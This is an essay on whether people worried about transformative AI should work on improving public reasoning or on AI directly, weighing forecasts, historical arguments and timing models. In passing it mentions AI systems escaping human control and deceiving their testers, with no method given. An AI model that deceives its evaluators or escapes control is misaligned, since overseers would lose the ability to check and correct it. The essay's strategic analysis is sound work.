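# Improving public reasoning or acting directly: what to do if transformative AI is near

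## What is being compared, and why does the date matter?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who study it worry that AI systems might escape human control, or that companies and governments might mishandle a change that comes too fast for them. They have responded with two kinds of work. Some have tried to improve how people reason in general, expecting that a wiser world would handle AI and other problems better. Others work on AI itself, through safety research, laws and agreements between AI companies.

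Which kind of work makes more sense depends in part on a person's AI timelines, meaning the probabilities that the person assigns to different arrival dates for transformative AI. Teaching people to think better is slow. A school course that a ministry approves in 2027 might reach its first pupils in 2029, and those pupils might hold their first responsible jobs in the late 2030s. With transformative AI forty years away, the delay hardly matters. With three years to go, the course has changed nothing by the time the important decisions fall due. (Timelines count as "short" when they put the arrival within about five years.)

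Public reasoning means how well people in general weigh evidence, judge claims, forecast and argue together. The definition includes arguing together because clever people can still reason badly as a group if they never change each other's minds.

### Broad and targeted work

A broad intervention raises a general capacity, such as reasoning, in the hope of helping with many future problems. A targeted intervention aims at one named problem through a specified route. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who favoured broad work for reasons drawn from history, made a similar distinction in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013). He asked whether people who care about the very long run should work on "specific pivotal challenges and opportunities" or on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

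A secondary-school course in probability and the weighing of evidence is a broad intervention. So is free software that checks the claims in a news article and shows where they came from. Programs that help people find out what is true, forecast or deliberate are usually called epistemic tools, and they are now mostly built on AI. Targeted interventions include searching for a technique that detects when an AI system is deceiving its testers, and proposing a law that requires developers to let outside auditors examine a model before its release.

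Broad interventions tend to be slower than targeted ones, but there are exceptions. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes the length of the causal chain between an action and its goal from the number of paths by which the action can reach that goal. Promoting peace lowers the risk of catastrophe by many long paths, while handing out bed nets works by one short path, since the nets keep mosquitoes from biting the families that hang them. How long an intervention takes depends mainly on the length of the chain. A claim-checking program is broad, yet a minister could start using it tomorrow. An audit law would take longer despite being targeted, because it has to be drafted and win a majority, and it needs auditors who know what to look for.

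It also matters whose reasoning improves. The general public influences AI indirectly, through votes, purchases and pressure on politicians. People with power over AI (company heads, ministers, legislators, senior officials) are far fewer, but a single better judgement by one of them could change what a company trains or what a government forbids. People working on AI risk already accept that the subject matters, but better reasoning would help them choose which research or policy to pursue and which to drop. Some organisations have focused on small groups from the start, among them the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs reasoning workshops. Results from one group are weak evidence about another, as a trial with fourteen-year-olds would be about what a workshop would do for the head of an AI company.

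### Where the hope came from

The best-known statement of the idea that general lessons in reasoning could do specific good is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), an essay on LessWrong, a website for people who want to think more clearly. A later LessWrong contributor, bc4026bd4aaa5b7fe, called it "something of a mission statement" for the movement that grew up there in *Book Review* (2023).

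Yudkowsky used religion as his example because he considered it a clear error that very intelligent people share. He compared it to a dead canary in a coal mine, which is a sign of bad air. Throwing out the canary doesn't improve the air. He then imagined a teacher who may teach any general method of reasoning but may not mention religion or hint at it. Five years later, someone surveys the students and a control group and counts how many in each have lost their religion. Yudkowsky asked what the teacher would have to teach for the two counts to differ.

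His answer was a set of fairly basic topics that he thought would fit into a single undergraduate course with no prerequisites. If they were taught widely enough, the general level of sanity would rise, and particular errors would disappear without anyone having to attack them one by one. This approach appeals to someone worried about AI because nobody would have to know in advance which mistakes people were going to make about it.

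Yudkowsky reported no such experiment. His evidence that even the best scientists lack the general skill was that some Nobel laureates hold religious beliefs. (Readers who don't share his view of religion can substitute any other widespread error.) But the laureates may have the skill and not use it on certain beliefs, in which case the course might not help them much. It would take experiments to tell which explanation is right.

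Two details of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay matter more now than when he wrote it. He imagined a survey five years after the lessons, and on a short timeline transformative AI would arrive by then. He also granted that when an error does direct and present harm, fighting the harm "takes precedence" over treating the error as a symptom. The founding text of the broad approach therefore already contains a concession to the targeted one.

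He was interested in reasoning and concerned about AI at the same time. He was a founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and at its 2009 summit he gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". According to The New Atlantis (2009), he dwelt on the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more plausible as it gains details, although each added detail makes it less probable. The magazine's correspondent thought this a ridiculous example because plausible and probable are different things. The title page of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, describes him as the leading researcher on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe by design, and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds an even better one.

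### What forecasters now expect

Three groups of forecasters show how widely current expectations differ. Each group predicts a date for a different milestone, and none of these milestones exactly matches the definition of transformative AI above. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in milestones.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists once an AI company would choose its AI researchers with no human ones over the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the group's latest dates for both in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November.

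The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panelists' estimates of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

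Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone, has run the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* since 2020. Manifold's copy of the question requires a single unified system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of the pages it cites, saved the Metaculus forecast as it stood on 15 March 2026.

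| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
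| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| Metaculus, as saved by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | first general AI system | median September 2032 |

Definitions explain only some of this spread. Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the panel's AGI are the closest pair, and in skill the first is the harder to reach (the panel adds a price limit). Yet the earlier date belongs to the harder milestone. The median expert put a quarter of the conditional probability before the end of 2039, which comes to something like a 20% chance of AGI by then once one allows for the chance that it never arrives this century. (Multiplying medians is rough, but the gap is not subtle.)

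The forecasts also differ partly because, since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel and Metaculus allow for laws, pauses and wars. Another part of the difference is due to timing, since the panel answered six months before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

That evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent eleven weeks studying how much Anthropic, a leading AI developer, uses AI to build AI. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that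 AI itself accounted for perhaps four fifths of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that outcome a probability of less than 4%.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the shift is in the right direction but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

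The group's forecasts have also shifted considerably. In January 2026, according to the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had just moved their date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the median dates for a similar coding milestone forward by more than a year, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. The next update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little. In November, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone who had designed a five-year programme around January's dates would have found it too slow by the end of the year.

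The later forecasts may still be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

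The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to forecast AI's impact in 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. This question is closer to transformative AI than any date for AGI is. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above. So people who think AGI is probably decades away still see about a one-in-three chance of a change as big as agriculture within fourteen years.

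For anyone choosing what to work on, though, the arrival of transformative AI may matter less than the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Mowshowitz lists this point among several alternative deadlines. Better reasoning has to affect decisions before then, which could be well before the world looks transformed. Lifland now worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

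### Planning for a few years and for a few decades

Even if we knew which expert to believe, the date would still be uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Metaculus forecast was also broad in October 2025, with a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive before October 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2045. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and concluded that none was reliable enough to confirm or rule out AGI arriving soon.

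Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer. This standard is hard for a single person or a small charity to meet, since few projects pay off both in eighteen months and in 2045. It is easier for everyone concerned with AI to meet as a group, because different people can prepare for different dates. Expecting AI soon is therefore not enough reason to dismiss slow work, nor is uncertainty about the date enough to justify it.

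How much of the effort should go to better reasoning then depends on three questions. How long after a programme starts does it have its first useful effect (the lag)? Do people keep the skill for months and years (durability), and do they use it on problems unlike the ones they practised on (transfer)? And if people do come to reason better, does that change what happens with AI?

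## Why might general improvement beat targeted work, dates aside?

Suppose for now that a slow programme loses nothing by being slow, because transformative AI is a long way off or nobody has any idea when it will come. Beckstead described the thoughts in his July 2013 talk on broad and targeted work as preliminary, but he had already set out much of his reasoning in his doctoral thesis that May.

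In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that the course humanity takes over its whole future matters most, because that future might last for millions or even billions of years. He called this course the world's development trajectory and suggested picturing it as a collection of graphs that plot wealth, technology, happiness or other quantities over time. A trajectory change alters the graphs for a very long time. Preventing human extinction would be an extreme example, but he also counted small changes that persist, such as the writing of the US Constitution, which could easily have turned out differently and is now hard to amend.

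He left open whether broad or targeted work does more for the trajectory. For targeted work he pointed to existential risks, which threaten extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile even for someone who knows almost nothing about the far future. Some of the threats are real, and companies, governments and charities have little incentive to deal with them. On his assumptions, lowering the risk by one in a million adds 10,000 years to the expected length of civilisation, whereas speeding up progress could realistically gain a few decades at best.

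The case for broad work rests on the smaller changes, which people rarely foresee. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. People could tell that the framing of the Constitution mattered, but an outsider would have struggled to say in advance which measures to press for. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, concluded from this that the worse you are at predicting something, the less your plans should depend on specific predictions about it. Better education, better science or more collective wisdom could produce many small improvements without anyone having to predict them.

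But broad plans depend on predictions too. A teacher of probability is betting that pupils who weigh evidence well will later make better decisions, and that those decisions will improve the far future. Beckstead admitted that it is "very subtle and speculative" to say how ordinary good deeds affect the trajectory, though he thought targeted work had a similar weakness, since people often can't tell whether research on AI risk is making progress. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, says that there is essentially no empirical evidence that people can make accurate and interesting predictions more than a century ahead, and that they aren't great at predicting the social world even a few years ahead. It is therefore easier to defend the more modest claim that people who reason better will handle the problems of their own lifetimes better.

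### The record of history

Advocates of broad work often argue from historical examples, several of which appear on the EA Forum. Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to make the best use of it. Drafting designs would have been pointless because he knew almost nothing about how a telephone might work. He would have done better to become a teacher or to fight political and religious threats to science. Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800, who would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom were worth promoting. In Gwern Branwen's version, an Englishman in 1500 who fears the destruction of humanity spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse, when he could have contributed to economic growth or made scientific discoveries.

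The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the underlying point in 1973, when he asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and whether we can foresee the technology of the next century. His point is more limited than that of the later stories. If we can't foresee particular technologies, we can't prepare for them, but it doesn't follow that we know which general improvements will help.

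All these altruists are imaginary, and the writers who invented them chose the right answers for them with hindsight. A real Englishman of 1500 who wanted to improve people's minds in general would probably have promoted piety, and he would have thought it the broadest intervention. Counting the broad and targeted projects people have actually started, and checking which did lasting good, would give better evidence. Tarsney suggests that compiling a data set of past attempts to influence the far future would be useful research.

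The history of asteroid tracking partly supports both the case for general improvement and the case for targeted work. Astronomers now know the positions of the vast majority of large asteroids near the Earth, which according to Beckstead has substantially reduced the risk of an impact like the one that many scientists blame for the extinction of the dinosaurs. Tracking asteroids is highly targeted work, but it depended on earlier technological progress, and whatever sped up that progress allowed the tracking to happen sooner. In 1500, a project to protect the Earth from asteroids would have been hopeless. Once people understood the threat and had good telescopes, targeted work was still needed to find the asteroids.

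Toby Ord, in a reply summarised on the EA Forum, thinks humanity is now in that later position. Most of the existential risk we face comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so work aimed at those technologies should achieve much more than similar work could have in earlier centuries. Tomasik doubted only our ability to choose specific issues "more than a few decades out". Unlike the reader in 1500, who had never seen a telephone, anyone worried about AI can already experiment on it with a laptop.

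Ord also observes that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, which should make extra money go further on targeted work. But with a ratio that large, broad work presumably includes ordinary schooling and scientific research. The ratio is therefore a good reason not to give extra money to education in general, but a much weaker reason not to fund a small programme that teaches people to weigh evidence.

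### Many steps or many paths

People often describe broad work as robust, meaning that it will probably do some good even if particular expectations turn out wrong. Whether it deserves this reputation depends on whether its breadth comes from a long causal chain or from many separate paths to the goal. (Some people call a long chain "indirect" and keep "broad" for many paths, a usage associated with an EA Forum comment that Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in December 2015.)

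Having several independent paths to a goal makes success more likely, even if each path is fragile. Suppose a plan needs five things to go right, one after another, and each has an 80% chance. The plan works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and every further step lowers that figure. If four such plans lead to the same goal, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.33)⁴, or about 80%.

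The calculation assumes that the four chains are independent, but in a programme to improve public reasoning they share a first step. Better reasoning might help with AI through voters, civil servants or engineers, but in every case the programme must first make people reason better, on problems that matter, long after it ends. If the chance of that is 20%, the programme has at most a 20% chance of working, however many paths follow. Experiments on whether the gains last and transfer to other problems therefore matter more to the case for broad work than another example of how better reasoning might be useful.

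Targeted work can also be useful in more than one way. A reliable test for deception in AI systems could help a developer's staff, an outside auditor and a regulator, and it would still help the other two if one ignored it.

### If everything passes through superintelligence

Beckstead's 2013 essay replied to people who wanted to work directly on existential risk. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, thought that many people would conclude on reflection that reducing this risk was the most valuable thing they could do, either by working on it directly or by donating to that work. Advocates of direct work often relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that losing humanity's future would be so bad that preventing it should dominate our impartial concern for humankind. But Bostrom told Beckstead that whether direct or indirect means reduce the risk best is "an altogether separate question".

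A more specific argument for direct work starts from the assumption that somebody will eventually build machine superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Once it exists, the machines or the people who control them will make most of the decisions that shape the future. Almost anything we do today can then affect the far future only by changing who builds superintelligence, for what purpose and with what safeguards. A donation of bed nets might improve the development of AI through a long chain of consequences, but it would be surprising if it did so better than work on AI. So anyone who cares about the far future should work on AI.

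This is the most serious objection to broad work, and if superintelligence really is coming, most of the argument is hard to resist, but its last step is a problem. Every Act of Parliament passes through Parliament, yet people who want to change the law sometimes do better by persuading voters than by lobbying MPs. The people who build and regulate AI use general reasoning to judge, for example, whether a test result is really reassuring or whether a rival company is as far ahead as it claims. Improving their judgement would therefore also change how superintelligence comes about. The argument shows that effort has to influence the development of AI somehow, but it doesn't show whether a year spent on a safety technique does more than a year spent improving the reasoning of the people who will use it.

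Even so, the argument weakens the case for general improvement. Wiser citizens might also give us better courts and pensions in 2090, but if superintelligence decides the far future, those benefits will affect it only if they first influence AI. Broad work looked robust because it could help in many ways, and many of those would then have no effect on the far future. Advocates also can't say they don't know what problems future people will face, since they know at least one, so they now have to explain how their programme would affect AI.

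Someone might object that superintelligence will leave little for general wisdom to influence. Vance (2013), commenting on Beckstead's essay on LessWrong, argued that far wiser posthumans could change anything they disliked about their society, whereas nobody can undo extinction. If so, only survival matters, and slightly improving today's values or institutions will have no lasting effect. Beckstead thought that problems in people's values might be an exception, because people whose values have changed may not see anything to fix. Another reply, from *Beyond Existential Risk* by the research organisation Forethought, is that values and institutions might be locked in this century, after which later generations couldn't easily change them.

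AI is the most likely cause of such a lock-in. Beckstead later recommended classifying AI under long-term path dependence and lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse, rather than under global catastrophic risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, lists questions that advanced AI would force us to face, such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of outer space. Magnus Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, considers it about as urgent to avoid horrific futures under human control as under AI control.

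If they are right, a technique that keeps AI under control would still leave people with a lot to decide, and good judgement would be valuable. But these questions have already been identified, so people can work on them directly, as a lawyer or philosopher could on the rights of digital beings. General reasoning has a clear advantage only on questions nobody has thought of yet. There will probably be some, and if AI speeds up change as much as Forethought expects, people won't have time to deal with them by trial and error.

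### A cause that people already loved

Some people who recommend better reasoning as a response to AI enjoyed thinking about reasoning before they worried about AI. It would be a lucky coincidence if their favourite subject were also the best way to help. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, called this pattern "suspicious convergence" in a 2016 essay.

The suspicion has a statistical basis. Suppose someone ranks a hundred projects by how interesting they are, and then by how much they reduce the danger from AI. If the two rankings are unrelated, the chance that the same project tops both is one in a hundred. A positive correlation raises that chance, but it has to be very strong before anyone should expect the same project to top both. Someone who reports that result has probably overrated the project on at least one of the lists.

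There are good replies to this suspicion. People who started working on public reasoning because they were worried about AI have no coincidence to explain. Targeted work attracts the same suspicion, since researchers who love machine learning tend to conclude that technical safety matters most, and lawyers tend to conclude that regulation does. An argument can also be correct whatever its author's motives. The suspicion is still a bigger problem for broad work, because other researchers usually see when a safety technique fails, while the benefits of broad work are vaguer and leave more room for wishful thinking.

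One way to check for it is to ask what changed when the goal changed. Beckstead had considered suffering in factory farms extremely important, at least by ordinary standards that count animals. Once he accepted that effects on the far future matter most, he ranked it much lower, because he thought that reducing it did very little to shape the far future. Whether or not he was right, the argument changed his priorities. If an organisation taught reasoning to promote general enlightenment, then adopted AI as its purpose and went on teaching the same lessons to the same people, the suspicion is probably justified.

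### Could better reasoning make things worse?

Better reasoning would also help AI developers, who might build dangerous systems sooner because of it. Bostrom asked a similar question in *Superintelligence* (2014), which was whether enhancing human cognition would be good. Smarter people would presumably build machine intelligence sooner, but they would also make faster progress on controlling it. He thought control might benefit more because it depends more on foresight. Developers can improve an AI system's abilities by trial and error, but their control of a superintelligence may have to work the first time.

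The comparison matters because speeding everyone up equally wouldn't help. Suppose developers need ten more years to build a superintelligence and safety researchers need twelve to learn how to control one. If better reasoning doubles everyone's speed, developers need five years and safety researchers need six, so control still comes too late. If it makes safety researchers 30% faster and developers only 5% faster, control takes about 9.2 years and building takes about 9.5, so control comes first.

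Bostrom was writing about cognitive ability, which isn't quite the same as good reasoning. A brilliant engineer can be terrible at admitting mistakes. Lessons that help people notice their mistakes sooner should, if they work, do more for caution than for engineering. An advocate might concede that this seems plausible only up to a point, because an AI company would also benefit from employees who abandon bad ideas quickly.

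It isn't clear whether faster general progress is good or bad. Beckstead illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that the big nuclear powers have a 1% chance of fighting each other in the next century, that such a war has a 1% chance of becoming a large nuclear exchange, and that the exchange has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that getting through the period in 99 years instead of 100 makes the war 1% less likely. Multiplying the four figures shows that the speed-up reduces the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. With ten billion expected years of civilisation at stake, that reduction is worth a hundred years. Beckstead accepted that a similar calculation might show the same speed-up losing a hundred years, but he doubted that the effects would cancel out.

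The philosophers Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the danger from AI may depend on the values of the governments and companies that are dominant when someone first develops AGI. If those values tend to improve over time, hastening AGI means the dominant governments and companies will have worse values when it arrives. Beckstead returned to the effects of faster AI progress in 2015. In *blogposts and other*, an annotated list of his writings, he describes the result as hard to summarise. The worry about hastening AGI gives a reasoning programme good reason to care about who takes part, because lessons for a developer's research staff might speed up AI, while lessons for voters or regulators are unlikely to speed it up much.

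### Are there many kinds of valuable work, or only a few?

Longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard argument for it supports only a modest version, minimal longtermism. On this version, it is extremely important that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermists also think that a very wide variety of work could greatly improve the far future, and that effects on the far future largely determine which option is best in nearly every decision people make. They think this would probably remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's output went to such work.

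If only the minimal version is true, improving public reasoning is justified only if it reduces the risk from AI or some other dangerous technology, and it competes with safety research for the same money. If the expansive version is true, a wiser public might be worth having for its many small effects on values, institutions and growth, and nobody would need to show how teaching people to reason better affects AI companies. Anyone convinced that we can influence the future only through superintelligence is already close to the minimal version.

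Greaves and Tarsney don't choose between the two, but they consider the arguments for the expansive version much more speculative. They are very uncertain about attempts to permanently improve moral values or political institutions. People have pulled these in competing directions for thousands of years and, unlike with extinction, there is no clear mechanism that would make the change last.

Still, they find room for general improvement within the minimal version. Better education could increase the supply of able scientists and officials and lead voters to demand better policies. Better collective foresight could let us predict when advanced AI will arrive, who will build it first and how quickly its abilities will grow. Many such aims also have immediate benefits, so governments and large charities already spend heavily on them, and a little more effort may achieve very little. Foresight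 is an exception, because few people work on it.

The balance could shift toward general improvement as targeted work grows, because the best targeted opportunities are taken first. Greaves and Tarsney worked through an example in which the world spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit. If the next dollar now does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the world should spend about 0.25% of its output on reducing the risk. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the world should spend about 71%.

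They also imagined two versions of a world that took the far future seriously. In one, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans. In the other, highly focused work soon runs out of good opportunities, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are competent government and a free, prosperous and well-educated population. They find the rice-and-beans world somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. In the more comfortable world, general improvement becomes the best option after focused work has received its funding. Even the lower of their two spending figures is about 250 times the level they started from, so for now the best candidate for broad funding is the part that others neglect, which on their account means funding forecasting before schooling.

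## How much does a slow programme lose when the deadline is near?

A slow programme may miss a near deadline. Timing also matters because some kinds of work are far more useful early on and others later.

### What to do early and what to leave until late

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), imagined someone who thinks AI is the greatest threat to humanity and spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better where to work. Ord called this handicap nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so work on a specific threat tends to be worth more when that threat is close.

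Other work gains from an early start. A movement that is training the wrong kind of specialist wastes fewer careers if it notices sooner. A degree is more useful early in a career than late. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until most of the willing have joined. Ord also thought that some research must begin early because its stages have to follow one another, but he was less certain of this. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

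Teaching people to reason would be among the things to do early, like earning a degree, if the skill lasts. Ord counted only improvements that last and need little upkeep, so a skill that people lose within a year wouldn't qualify, however early they learned it.

Ord guessed that research on specific risks done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on building capacity or choosing a direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Both guesses assumed that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of building capacity and choosing a direction, with more work on specific risks after that. That decade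 ended in 2024, so even someone who accepts his whole argument and never shortened their timelines should by now be shifting from building general capacities to using them.

### Why the chance of an early deadline matters

Ord reasoned mostly as if the deadline were known. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers an unknown deadline. If AI comes early, only the people already working to make it safe can help. Each of them then contributes a larger share of the work than if AI comes late, because most of the people who will have worked on it by then haven't started yet.

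He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI arriving "later" (in the following 50). The value of a little extra work is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, he expected the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Each doubling of the work then helps equally, so the benefit of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total. If safety research gets 100 researcher-years before an early deadline and 1,000 before a late one, an extra year adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the problem in the early case.

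The full comparison multiplies three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (nₛ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₛ)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is likely to be, and r is the total work each problem will receive by its deadline. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for the early case was about three times as valuable, although they thought that case less than a quarter as likely.

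That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. A 1% boost today is then still a 1% boost whenever the deadline falls, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two results and was wary of relying on either figure. The estimates of rₗ ÷ rₛ ran from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 in the first calculation changes 3.3 to 0.46, which reverses the conclusion.

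He counted arrival by 2035 as "soon". Anyone who trusts the Metaculus median of 2032 should now think arrival by 2035 at least as likely as arrival in the following 50 years, which raises the ratio from 0.22 to at least 1. With a ratio of 1 and the other medians unchanged, work for the early case is 15 times as valuable as work for the later case on the first assumption and three times as valuable on the second. The other inputs have surely changed since 2015 too, so I wouldn't put weight on the exact figures, but even exponential growth no longer makes work for the later case more valuable.

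Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect early scenarios partly because they hate to look silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for a scenario with a 1% chance will very probably seem, in hindsight, to have wasted those years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later presented a formal model that also supports spending more now.

These calculations apply to work that can be finished before an early deadline. A programme to improve public reasoning may take longer, so the calculation has to include its lag.

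### A worked example

The example below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. It needs a lag, a number of years over which the programme grows to full effect, and a probability for each date on which AI might arrive. Until the lag is over, the effect is zero. After that, it is the number of years since the lag ended divided by the years of growth, up to a maximum of 100%. Multiplying the effect at each date by the probability of that date, and adding up, gives the expected effect.

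Suppose a slow programme starts at the end of 2026, has a lag of 5 years and then grows evenly to full effect over 15 years. A fast programme starts on the same day, has a lag of 6 months and reaches its full effect over the next 2 years, but that effect is only a third as large. Transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, 2035 or 2045. The probabilities of these dates are 30%, 40% and 30% under a spread-out forecast, and 60%, 30% and 10% under an early one. Every figure in the table is a percentage of the slow programme's full effect.

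| Programme | AI in 2028 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 | Expected, spread-out forecast | Expected, early forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 27% | 93% | 39% | 17% |
| Fast | 25% | 33% | 33% | 31% | 28% |

Which programme is better depends on the forecast. Nearly three quarters of the slow programme's 39% comes from the 2045 case, so its supporters are relying mainly on an outcome they consider 30% likely. If the other two dates keep their proportions from the spread-out forecast, the programmes tie when the chance of 2028 reaches about 47%. That is well within the 35–65% range in Lifland and colleagues' conditional forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

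Real forecasts cover more than three dates, but we can still use them to estimate an upper limit on the slow programme's expected effect. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Even if the slow programme had its full effect in every case after January 2037, its expected effect would be at most about 31% of the full effect.

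Ord's own forecast was much broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He used it to defend slow projects. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. The slow programme has the same five-year lag but then needs another 15 years to reach full strength. It would be at just under half strength on Ord's median date, and under his probabilities it keeps at most about 64% of its value.

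Ord also guessed that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next. His examples were Giving What We Can, a society of donors he launched with William MacAskill in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance, which has gone in ten years from an unfamiliar phrase to a field with hundreds of practitioners. Both examples succeeded, though, and including slow projects that failed would lower the average payoff. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and argued for a balanced mix.

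One option is to do fast work now and start the slow programme only if 2028 passes without transformative AI. In the example, waiting lowers the slow programme's expected effect under the spread-out forecast from 39% to 29%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues more generally that people can't always postpone such work without some loss. But two years of effort on something more urgent may be worth losing a quarter of the effect.

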